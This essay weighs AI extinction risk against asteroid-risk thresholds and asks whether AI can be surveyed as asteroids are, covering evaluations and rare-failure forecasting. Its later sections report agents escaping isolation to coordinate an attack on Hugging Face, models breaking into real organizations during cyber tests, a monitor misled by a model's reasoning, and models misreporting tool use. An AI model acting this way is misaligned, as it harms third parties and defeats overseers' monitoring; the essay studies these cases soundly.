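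If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, an extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year, the asteroid test's limit, has an expected cost of $80 million a year for a population of 8 billion. A project with that risk would pass a cost-benefit test if it were worth more than that to the world. At Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the expected cost is $80 a year, which is too little to justify canceling a collider. If his 10¹⁷ future lives count as much as present ones, though, the same risk has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. For a project with real benefits, the right limit therefore depends far more on the value of future people than on asteroids or nuclear waste.

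Another reply is that nobody could live by such limits, because too many ordinary activities carry some risk that no one can prove to be so small. Kent calls this defeatist. He notes that regulators already work with limits of 1 in a million, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have considerably tightened the bounds on the risk from RHIC. He concedes that some interesting experiments might have to wait, or never happen. His answer is convincing for colliders, where cosmic rays provide evidence. But most new technologies have no natural version to examine, and no amount of study would prove that their risk is below 10⁻¹⁵.

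At least one person seems to have set a limit with the benefits in mind. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found no such calculation. The Los Alamos analysis gave physical reasons why the air would not catch fire, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made up the number and that it was "far, far too large".

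Compton never corrected Buck's interview, so Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as about the highest risk he would accept to get the bomb in wartime. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. It is also 3,000 times what the asteroid test allows for a whole year. Almost none of the people at risk knew that the project existed.

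### What the test implies for AI

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, applied a version of the asteroid test in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the extinction risk from AI should be "comparable or better than the background risk that we face from asteroids". He thought humanity would accept something close to 1 in 100 million a year. That is the impact rate for a 10 km asteroid, without Kent's allowance for survivors, so Russell's limit is ten times looser than Kent's.

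Common estimates of the risk from AI are far above either figure. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 1 in a million for asteroids and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, which is 100,000 times as high. Other people expect the danger sooner. A 10 percent risk over one decade is about 1 percent a year, or ten million times 1 in a billion. The table compares this annual risk with each of the limits above, using today's population of 8 billion.

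| Limit on extinction risk | Per year | Expected deaths a year at the limit | How far a 10 percent risk over a decade exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste rule, applied to each individual | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10,000 times |
| Russell's figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million times |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million times |
| Kent's limit from the waste rule | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 | 10 trillion times |

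The estimates for AI may be far too high. Stern, a data scientist, puts the danger much lower than Ord does and regards such numbers as rough rankings that nobody can check. The surveyed experts also disagree with each other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. These figures also include the permanent loss of human control over the future, which some people would survive, whereas the asteroid test covers only extinction.

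Yet the estimates could be far too high without changing the result. If 10 percent is a thousand times too high, the risk over the decade is 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is still 10,000 times the asteroid test's limit. AI would pass only if its risk for the whole decade were below 1 in 100 million.

Nobody could be that confident from judgment alone. Suppose a skeptic is 99.9 percent sure that the worriers are mistaken, but grants that if they are right, the risk is 10 percent. The skeptic's own estimate of the risk is then 1 in 10,000, and AI fails the test. It would pass only if the skeptic's chance of being mistaken were less than 1 in 10 million. Physicists could argue for that sort of confidence about strangelets because cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years. There is no equivalent evidence for AI, nor would there have been for most powerful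 inventions when they were new. Failing the test is therefore not enough to show that people should stop building AI, but it does undermine the claim that the extinction risk from AI is no worse than the risk from asteroids.

The philosopher Huw Price uses the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) as a slogan for the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Some eminent researchers share that view, and Price doesn't claim to know that they are wrong. He argues that they carry a heavier burden of proof than their opponents because a mistake on their side would do much more harm. Criminal courts similarly demand more proof from the prosecution than from the defense.

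This fills a gap in the asteroid test, which compares every extinction risk with one fixed number and offers no guidance for a danger that might kill a tenth of humanity. Price's principle gives a reason to take AI risk seriously at probabilities far below 10 percent, without implying that people must stop as soon as the risk exceeds some level. IAWN's 1 percent threshold for asteroid warnings works the same way.

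Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The number is hard to use because it isn't clear what would count as a flight. It is also too lenient by his own principle. If a serious air accident kills about 200 people, extinction would kill 40 million times as many, and an equivalent limit would be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per flight. That is close to Kent's figure and faces the same objection, that such a strict rule would prohibit almost everything. Price acknowledges this problem in general terms but thinks it is irrelevant to AI for now, because experts' probability estimates are very far from tiny.

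### A risk that people choose to create

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system exists only if people choose to build it, and they can build it later or not at all. Kent objected to adding an avoidable risk to an unavoidable one, so by his reasoning this difference makes the comparison with asteroids less favorable to AI.

Whether AI is avoidable depends on who is deciding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Any one of them could stop, but the others might continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. Pausing is a state's best choice if the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold, which depends on how far ahead or behind the state is. If the risk is below both states'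 thresholds, both race, because each fears being overtaken more than catastrophe. The model uses a risk estimate of 15 percent.

A developer in such a race could revive the argument that Kent rejected, saying that its rivals will create most of the danger anyway, so its own contribution is small next to a risk that already exists. Kent's answer would be the same as for asteroids, that one risk doesn't justify another. The developer would have a better case if its participation reduced the total risk, for instance because it was more careful than the company it displaced. But it would have to show that the total fell, and comparing its own share with everyone else's wouldn't do that.

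#### Benefits and delay

One benefit people expect from AI is protection against other disasters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records five speakers who reason that a superintelligent AI is more likely to prevent humanity's destruction than to cause it, because it could identify and remove other threats.

McAleese (2022) tests part of this argument in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* by asking how delaying superintelligent AI by a year would change total existential risk. Natural hazards such as impacts add a little risk every year, while superintelligent AI brings most of its risk when it arrives. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Ord puts the risk from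 all natural hazards together at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 0.0001 percentage points per year. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

Human-made dangers such as engineered diseases and nuclear war are a better reason than asteroids to hurry AI development. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, which leaves about 7 percent for everything other than AI, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Delay still looks better if a year of research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, but not if it lowers the risk by less than 0.07 points. McAleese's comparison also leaves out the ordinary benefits that delay would postpone, such as better medicine. These could easily outweigh the AI risk for someone who thinks it is very small. But protection from asteroids can't be much of the justification for AI, because the danger from asteroids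 is so small.

#### Consent

People often take risks that they would not want imposed on them. Kent considers the argument that humanity, like an individual with a dangerous hobby, might reasonably accept some danger for a richer life. He replies that policy should count lives because almost everyone values them. Another weakness of the comparison is that someone with a dangerous hobby mostly risks their own life. A company that builds a dangerous AI system also risks the lives of people who don't use its products or own its shares, including those who think it should stop.

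Consent became a public controversy in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Many readers had not known that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction.

Nobody can ask 8 billion people for individual permission, and if one refusal could block a project, no one could build anything risky. Kent suggests that societies agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment help decide whether it meets them. The approval of the RHIC collider shows why these steps are needed. The Brookhaven group first described a risk bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and the US government relied partly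 on that report when it let the collider start. The group withdrew the reassurance after Kent's criticism, but he knew of no attempt to seek a new authorization. Approval by an elected government is a poor substitute for the consent of everyone affected, because the government answers only to its own citizens, but it can at least refuse permission.

#### LeCun's opposite conclusion

The AI researcher Yann LeCun also starts from the fact that people choose to build AI, but he finds it reassuring. "We have agency in building it," he told The Hub (2023), so people can design it to be safe, and if that proves impossible, "we're just not going to build it". He compared the problem to making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in 1930 because the engines did not yet exist. He also cited technologies that people abandoned as too dangerous, such as nuclear-powered cars. In his view, AI will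 improve gradually, in systems that researchers can test and switch off, so there will be no single moment when everything is at stake.

According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun said in the debate that the existential risk from AI was as low as that of being wiped out by an asteroid, which his opponent Max Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Von Wendt worries a great deal about AI, but he agrees that a risk so small would be no cause for concern. So he and LeCun both accept something like the asteroid risk as a limit, and they disagree about whether the risk from AI is within it.

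Steven Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* explains part of the disagreement with an analogy. An outside observer can say that the danger of fire spreading through a modern city is small, but it is small because people take it seriously enough to maintain fire departments and building codes. LeCun's low figure similarly assumes the safety work that he expects people to do. Tegmark and his debating partner Yoshua Bengio wanted people to admit the danger so that they would do that work. Byrnes also thinks LeCun's proposed design for safe AI would fail for technical reasons, and that this is the main point on which they differ.

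The comparison with turbojets is only partly reassuring. Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from engine failures and crashes, but nobody could learn from an extinction. LeCun argues that small systems will show their faults before large ones can do serious harm. This would hold if dangerous behavior appeared early and people responded to it. His other assurance, that people won't build what they can't make safe, depends on who decides what is safe. In the same interview he called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and expected better designs to replace them within five years. Three and a half years later, companies are still making systems of that kind more powerful.

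### The deflection dilemma

Planetary defense could create a danger, because technology that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. The idea goes back at least to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, but the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro made it famous thirty years later, when some weapons scientists were proposing to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives.

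In 1994 astronomers knew of only about 100 asteroids around a kilometer wide. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that among so few, only about one a century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. Explosions totaling about 60 megatons could redirect one candidate, the asteroid 1991 OA, into a collision in 2070. But the whole population was probably about 2,000, and if a survey cataloged nearly all of them, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one. Sagan and Ostro wrote that steering an asteroid into Earth is harder than steering one away, but not by orders of magnitude.

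They put the chance of a civilization-disrupting impact in the next century at about 1 in 5,000. Nobody could calculate the chance that a dictator, a religious fanatic or a careless technician would cause one, but they thought it was probably much higher. Because warning times would be long, they saw almost no disadvantage in waiting, so they recommended carrying out the survey and developing deflection technology only after astronomers found an asteroid that called for it. They did not recommend the same approach for comets, because they thought an adequate defense was unaffordable and would create new risks that were even less acceptable. Sagan used a story about the ancient city of Camarina in Sicily, retold in Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance*, to show how removing one danger can expose people to another. The city's people drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had been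 holding back their enemies, who then destroyed them.

Natural impact risk sets a limit on the risk from a deflection system because, as with the nuclear devices that Marks wants kept ready, the system has to remove more danger than it adds. By Sagan and Ostro's figures, the chance of misuse had to stay below 1 in 5,000 per century. Only about 5 percent of the large asteroids are still undiscovered, so the same reasoning would now require a chance below about 1 in 100,000 per century. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the limit would immediately become much looser, because an impact would be close to certain without deflection.

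The same rule can apply to AI insofar as people defend it as protection against other existential threats. AI would then have to remove more existential risk than it adds. By Ord's estimates it can't, because AI poses a 10 percent risk this century and everything else poses about 7 percent. Someone who put the AI risk at 1 percent would conclude that AI could meet the rule, provided that it removed most of the other risk.

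#### Replies and later work

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (2024) gives the fullest reply to Sagan and Ostro (SSSB stands for small solar system body). Steering an asteroid into Earth is harder than making it miss, because Earth takes up a tiny part of the space around it. Other countries would probably see the asteroid coming and could push it away. It would take months or years to arrive, by which time the quarrel might be over, and a large one would also harm the attacker's own country. Even a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would find a biological weapon much cheaper. A RAND Corporation study also concluded that asteroids would have little appeal for countries that already have nuclear weapons.

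These are good reasons to think that a rational government would not use asteroids as weapons. Sagan and Ostro mainly feared irrational ones, and gave the example of Hitler's 1945 order to destroy what Germans needed to survive. The argument about biological weapons is a better answer to this fear, because even a madman is likely to choose the easier method. But the limit is so low that showing that misuse is unlikely may not be enough. The 2024 reply doesn't estimate the probability of misuse or compare it with the natural risk, which Sagan and Ostro had asked for. It also accepts that the danger could grow if people settle the solar system, an argument it takes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. A colony on Mars could move asteroids more easily than Earth could, and would not suffer from the effects on Earth's climate.

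Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* returned to the dilemma after the DART mission of 2022. According to the article, Sagan put the chance of needing to divert an asteroid in any 50 years at 1 in 10,000 and thought the chance of misuse was almost certainly larger. DART went against Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait, though a spacecraft that rams a small asteroid is a much weaker tool than a series of nuclear explosions. Governments have otherwise done what the two recommended. They have paid for surveys, and they have no deflection system ready, probably because of cost as much as fear of misuse.

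Some recent proposals try to reduce the danger that deflection technology will be misused by controlling who acts and how. The Outer Space Institute (2023), a Canadian research network, says the best response to an asteroid threat would, among other things, avoid nuclear explosives and involve the cooperation of all spacefaring countries. *Why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad* argues that governments should oversee deflection research as they do other research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

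Accidents may be more likely than attacks. Jordan Stone, writing in 2025, worries about companies that plan to mine asteroids near Earth. One such company, AstroForge, sent a probe toward a near-Earth asteroid in February 2025 and lost contact with it on the way. A mining craft could change an asteroid's path by colliding with it, pushing on it with its engines for months, or removing material. If the company kept its plans secret, the orbits in astronomers' catalogs would be wrong. In the scenario Stone finds most realistic, negligence gradually raises an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth in 2040 from 0.5 to 10 percent, and someone has to launch a mission to deflect it.

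Stone predicts that such changes will contribute more than nature to the risk of a globally catastrophic impact over the next century. This is possible mainly because surveys have made the natural risk so small. Stone concedes that none of these effects alone is likely to alter an orbit much, and does not estimate their combined probability. Stone proposes an international panel that would write guidelines for missions to asteroids and collect data on any orbits the missions change. The panel would also have to decide, among other questions, how large a change to an asteroid's orbit would be acceptable.

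## Can dangerous AI be surveyed as asteroids are?

Astronomers can state the residual risk from asteroids because they have a catalog of them. Four facts about asteroids make this possible. Astronomers can count them, and can estimate how many they haven't found. Asteroids obey known laws of motion, so astronomers can use an orbit measured this year to predict an asteroid's position decades from now, unless someone, such as a mining company, secretly moves it. And asteroids don't react to being watched. AI differs on all four points, though on some more than others.

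### Estimating what nobody has found

Astronomers estimate the number of undiscovered asteroids from how often they see known ones again. Suppose telescopes see 100 asteroids over 1 km this year, and 90 are already in the catalog. If known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to see, those 100 are a fair sample, and about 90 percent of all such asteroids have been found. If the catalog lists 850, the total is 850 ÷ 0.9, or about 940. Biologists count wild animals in much the same way, by marking some and checking how many of those they catch later are marked. *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids* (Harris, 2014) describes estimating the population and estimating completeness, the share already found, as the same task.

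The assumption of equal visibility is wrong, since some asteroids remain undiscovered because they are hard to see. If the unknown ones in the example are half as easy to see, the ten new ones represent twenty, and the catalog holds 90 of every 110, or 82 percent. Harris corrects for differences in visibility by simulating asteroid orbits and calculating which asteroids the telescopes would detect. Surveys are nearly 1,000 times more efficient at detecting 10 m asteroids that approach Earth unusually slowly than at detecting others of that size.

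Astronomers can check their estimate of the number of near-earth asteroids in several ways. *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* (2021) corrected an error in earlier estimates, which came from the Minor Planet Center's practice of rounding brightness to the nearest tenth of a magnitude, and estimated that there are 940 asteroids over 1 km, give or take 10. Applying the method separately to four surveys with different telescopes produced no significant difference between them. Replacing the simulated orbits with a newer set also made almost no difference. The number above a given diameter is less certain than the number above a given brightness, because telescopes measure brightness and diameter has to be inferred from it.

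NEO Surveyor will provide another check. Grav expects the telescope to see about 77 percent of the asteroids already in the catalog. If it sees far fewer, astronomers will know it is performing worse than planned and can adjust their estimate of how many unknown asteroids it has missed.

None of this helps with objects that a survey can't detect. Comets far beyond Jupiter never appear among the year's sightings, so they don't lower the share of sightings that are of known objects, and a survey could miss all of them and still seem complete.

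### What AI evaluations count

It is less clear what an AI survey would count. Someone could list every existing model, but a model's danger depends on what it does in particular circumstances, and there is no list of those circumstances. The systems that worry people most don't exist yet, whereas every asteroid that could hit Earth this century is already in orbit.

Developers and outside testers examine models with evaluations, which are sets of tasks or situations with a way of scoring the response. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates capability evaluations, which test what models can do, from alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether they will misbehave. The institute calls tests for misbehavior "still nascent". In a typical capability evaluation, a model tries to break into a practice computer and retrieve a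 hidden piece of text. Success proves that the model can do it, but failure doesn't prove that it can't, because a better prompt or more attempts might have worked.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to an asteroid survey. The OpenAI researchers took a random sample of users' real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Another model graded the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about which tools were used, and an automated audit looked for new kinds.

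The audit works a little like re-detection. If it finds only familiar kinds of misbehavior, the list is probably close to complete for kinds common enough to appear. The researchers know of only one significant new kind in these releases, which they call calculator hacking, where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit would have caught this before release, but one fairly common behavior is a weak test of the audit's sensitivity.

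For GPT-5.4, the team predicted in advance that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of conversations, and an audit after release found none. But at a billion replies a day, a kind just under that limit could happen 30,000 times a day. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding tool. The main study could not have detected failures that occur only there, which are like the distant comets in this respect.

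Amateur astronomers can search the sky with their own telescopes, but outsiders studying an AI model lack its recent conversations, which only the developer has. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. About 64 percent of the time, predictions from the public chats were right about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

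### Forecasting rare behavior

No equivalent of the laws of motion predicts how a model will respond to a request it has never received, so researchers have looked for statistical regularities that let them extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, mainly from Anthropic; not the economist Jones) starts from the fact that a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if asked 1,000 times. Each request therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

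The team found that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst request in n, then approximately

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten worst requests in the test. Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000, and the worst in 1,000 gets one 1 time in 100. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The formula says that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase. The worst request in 10,000 would have a probability of 10^(−1.33), or about 5 percent, and the worst in 100,000 would have 10^(−0.89), or 13 percent. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw no harmful answer could still expect trouble at 100,000.

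To test this, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They made forecasts from small batches and compared them with what happened in large ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the batch sizes they tried, the share was 72 percent. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in practice.

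An error of a factor of ten would be large for an asteroid's orbit, but some early estimates of how often asteroids hit were at least as far off. A more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume the test requests and the real ones come from the same population, and they didn't test what happens when that assumption fails. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests that popular models receive.

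Later work estimates the individual probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five fairly small open models the same 313 harmful questions. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when asked each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked each 10,000 times. Asking that often takes a lot of compute, so the team altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original would give it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model directly. But the team found that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could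 shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one question is a poor guide to the next.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with a standard test built from difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the test 54 percent. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, which the method predicted in 1.7 replies per 100,000 but which occurred in 35, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. But on average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would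 misbehave as often as the previous model.

Rates also drift after release. In these data, the typical rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's instructions. An asteroid's orbit barely changes between observations, so astronomers can combine data from many years.

Catastrophic behavior would probably be much rarer than anything these teams measured. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 percent, yet a model answering a billion requests a day would fail this way 100 times a day. Even an accurate failure rate would not show how much harm each failure did.

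#### Reactions to being watched

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Jones and colleagues point out that someone trying to misuse a model will change tactics when a request fails, and that users will find new uses for more capable models. Developers also try to remove the failures they find, so a forecast may no longer describe the model that reaches the public. Astronomers don't face similar problems until someone launches a mission to move an asteroid.

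### Can incidents stand in for craters?

Besides telescope surveys, evidence about how often asteroids strike comes from craters on the Moon, which record billions of years of impacts, and from instruments that detect small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere. Harris considers these explosions a good guide to the number of objects up to about 5 m wide, and surveys a better guide from about 50 or 100 m upward. For sizes in between, he suggests joining the two estimates with a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. This is reasonable because small and large asteroids belong to one population, whose numbers fall fairly smoothly as size increases.

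AI now also has a record of small incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

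The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organizations, three organizations in all. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In August the company found a seventh run, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed.

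The UK AI Security Institute had a similar case in late July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a test with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute then scanned about 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

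#### What the counts can't show

It is tempting to divide the number of incidents by the number of tests. The table shows why the answer means little.

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs in Anthropic's first review | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs in Anthropic's later search | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack | tens of thousands of agents | a few percent at most |

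The two Anthropic rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. Anthropic hasn't published the most useful denominator, which would be the number of runs in which a model was told to attack a target, couldn't reach it, and had an open connection to the internet. A rate based on that number would still apply only to tests of this kind. The company thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where people aren't asking the model to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are running.

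The events weren't independent either. Seven hundred agents joined one attack because they had found each other, so METR's figure could count as 700 incidents or one. All of Anthropic's cases came from exercises built by the same outside partner. Asteroid impacts are independent of one another, which is why a handful of them can support an estimate of their frequency.

The rate also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures aren't real-world frequencies, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often such situations arise. But they suggest that a record of one model's incidents may be out of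 date within months, whereas the rate of asteroid strikes is the same for the next century as for the last.

#### What the counts do show

Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts resembles re-detection. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. By the astronomers' arithmetic, this suggests that the company has found nearly all incidents this severe, but four is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had known of only half the incidents, there would have been a 1-in-16 chance that all four it found were already known.

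The assumption of equal visibility is also doubtful here, and for a worse reason than in astronomy. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. The incident that worried the company most was therefore also the hardest to detect this way. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the intrusion, so a database that relies on public reports would have missed both cases.

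The counts do show that models will sometimes break into real systems under certain conditions, and that developers can fail to notice for months. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of anything so severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing for Planned Obsolescence, was surprised by it and called it "a major warning shot". Another count would be less useful than answers to the questions that METR, according to The Decoder, wants future inquiries to settle: what safeguards were active, whether training caused the behavior, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

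Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* tries to extend the record of small AI incidents to the largest possible one, much as Harris extends his line. It fits statistical distributions to past incidents to estimate the chance that one would kill 8 billion people. The highest result was about 0.1 percent, and the paper describes the fit as "tenuous and poor". A larger asteroid does the same thing as a smaller one, but with more energy. It isn't clear that a break-in at a software company and a permanent loss of human control differ only in size.

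### Where the 10 percent comes from

There is no usable record of how often AI catastrophes occur, so the best-known probabilities are personal estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, says 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10 to 25 percent, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun offers no number but considers such a catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". By contrast, the three orbit centers' peak estimates for 2024 YR4 were less than one percentage point apart.

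Some of the disagreement arises because people are estimating different outcomes. Hinton's figure is for human extinction. Amodei's 25 percent was the chance that things go "really, really badly", and other people include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. The estimates also cover different periods, and many have no date. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Axios.

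Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Axios adds that, inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A 10 percent chance that all 8 billion people die would mean 800 million expected deaths, but that calculation isn't justified if the person who said 10 percent only meant "I don't know, and it could happen".

Poole (2025), in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, calls these figures pseudo-scientific, and the article's subheading lists asteroid strikes among the catastrophes that are far more likely than an AI apocalypse. The criticism is fair, but the ranking is also a probability estimate. Surveys have reduced the estimated yearly chance of a global disaster from an asteroid to about 1 in 14 million, so ranking AI below asteroids requires more confidence than Hinton's guess does.

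#### Estimates from comparable cases

Freitas-Groff makes a rough estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. He looks at classes of events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and at how often those events ended in extinction. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes are used and how they are combined.

One class is inventions that people once feared, none of which has caused human extinction. A standard statistical rule still puts the estimate above zero, at 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. Seven broad types of invention would give about 6 percent, and 81 separate inventions would give 0.6 percent. These are close to the highest and lowest figures Freitas-Groff reports for the class. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how inventions are counted, such as whether all nuclear weapons count as one invention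 or several.

Other reference classes give quite different estimates. Extinction threats with some scientific estimate, including asteroids and exploding stars, average about 0.005 percent. The share of species that died out when a far more intelligent species arrived averages about 7 percent. Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. Someone whose estimate is near 10 percent probably thinks AI will be more like the arrival of humans among mammoths than like earlier inventions.

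### Tegmark's astronomers

Tegmark (2023), a physicist, asks readers of *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* to imagine that astronomers have discovered a large incoming asteroid and that half of them give it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. People would surely rush to deflect it. He then cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and argues that the response has mostly been denial, mockery and resignation.

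The imaginary poll is odd, because astronomers don't determine impact probabilities by voting. They share their measurements, and independent centers calculate nearly the same probability. If half of them said 10 percent or more and the other half said much less, they would first look for a mistake. They might reasonably disagree about whether humanity would survive the impact, but by then they would agree on whether it was coming.

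New evidence also affects the two kinds of 10 percent differently. For an orbit-based estimate, new observations rule out some of the possible paths, and anyone can calculate which, so the probability ends up near 0 or 100 percent, usually long before the impact date. Over many asteroids, astronomers can also check whether about one in ten of those whose estimated chance of impact reaches 10 percent actually hits.

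People have no agreed way to decide how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate of AI risk. Suppose two people agree that the Hugging Face attack was ten times as likely in a world where AI ends in catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. Someone who started at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 10 to 9, or 53 percent. Someone who started at 1 in 10,000 should move to about 1 in 1,000, so the two would still be far apart. In practice, they wouldn't agree on the factor of ten either. An investigator saw a warning shot, while Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, a view it later revised.

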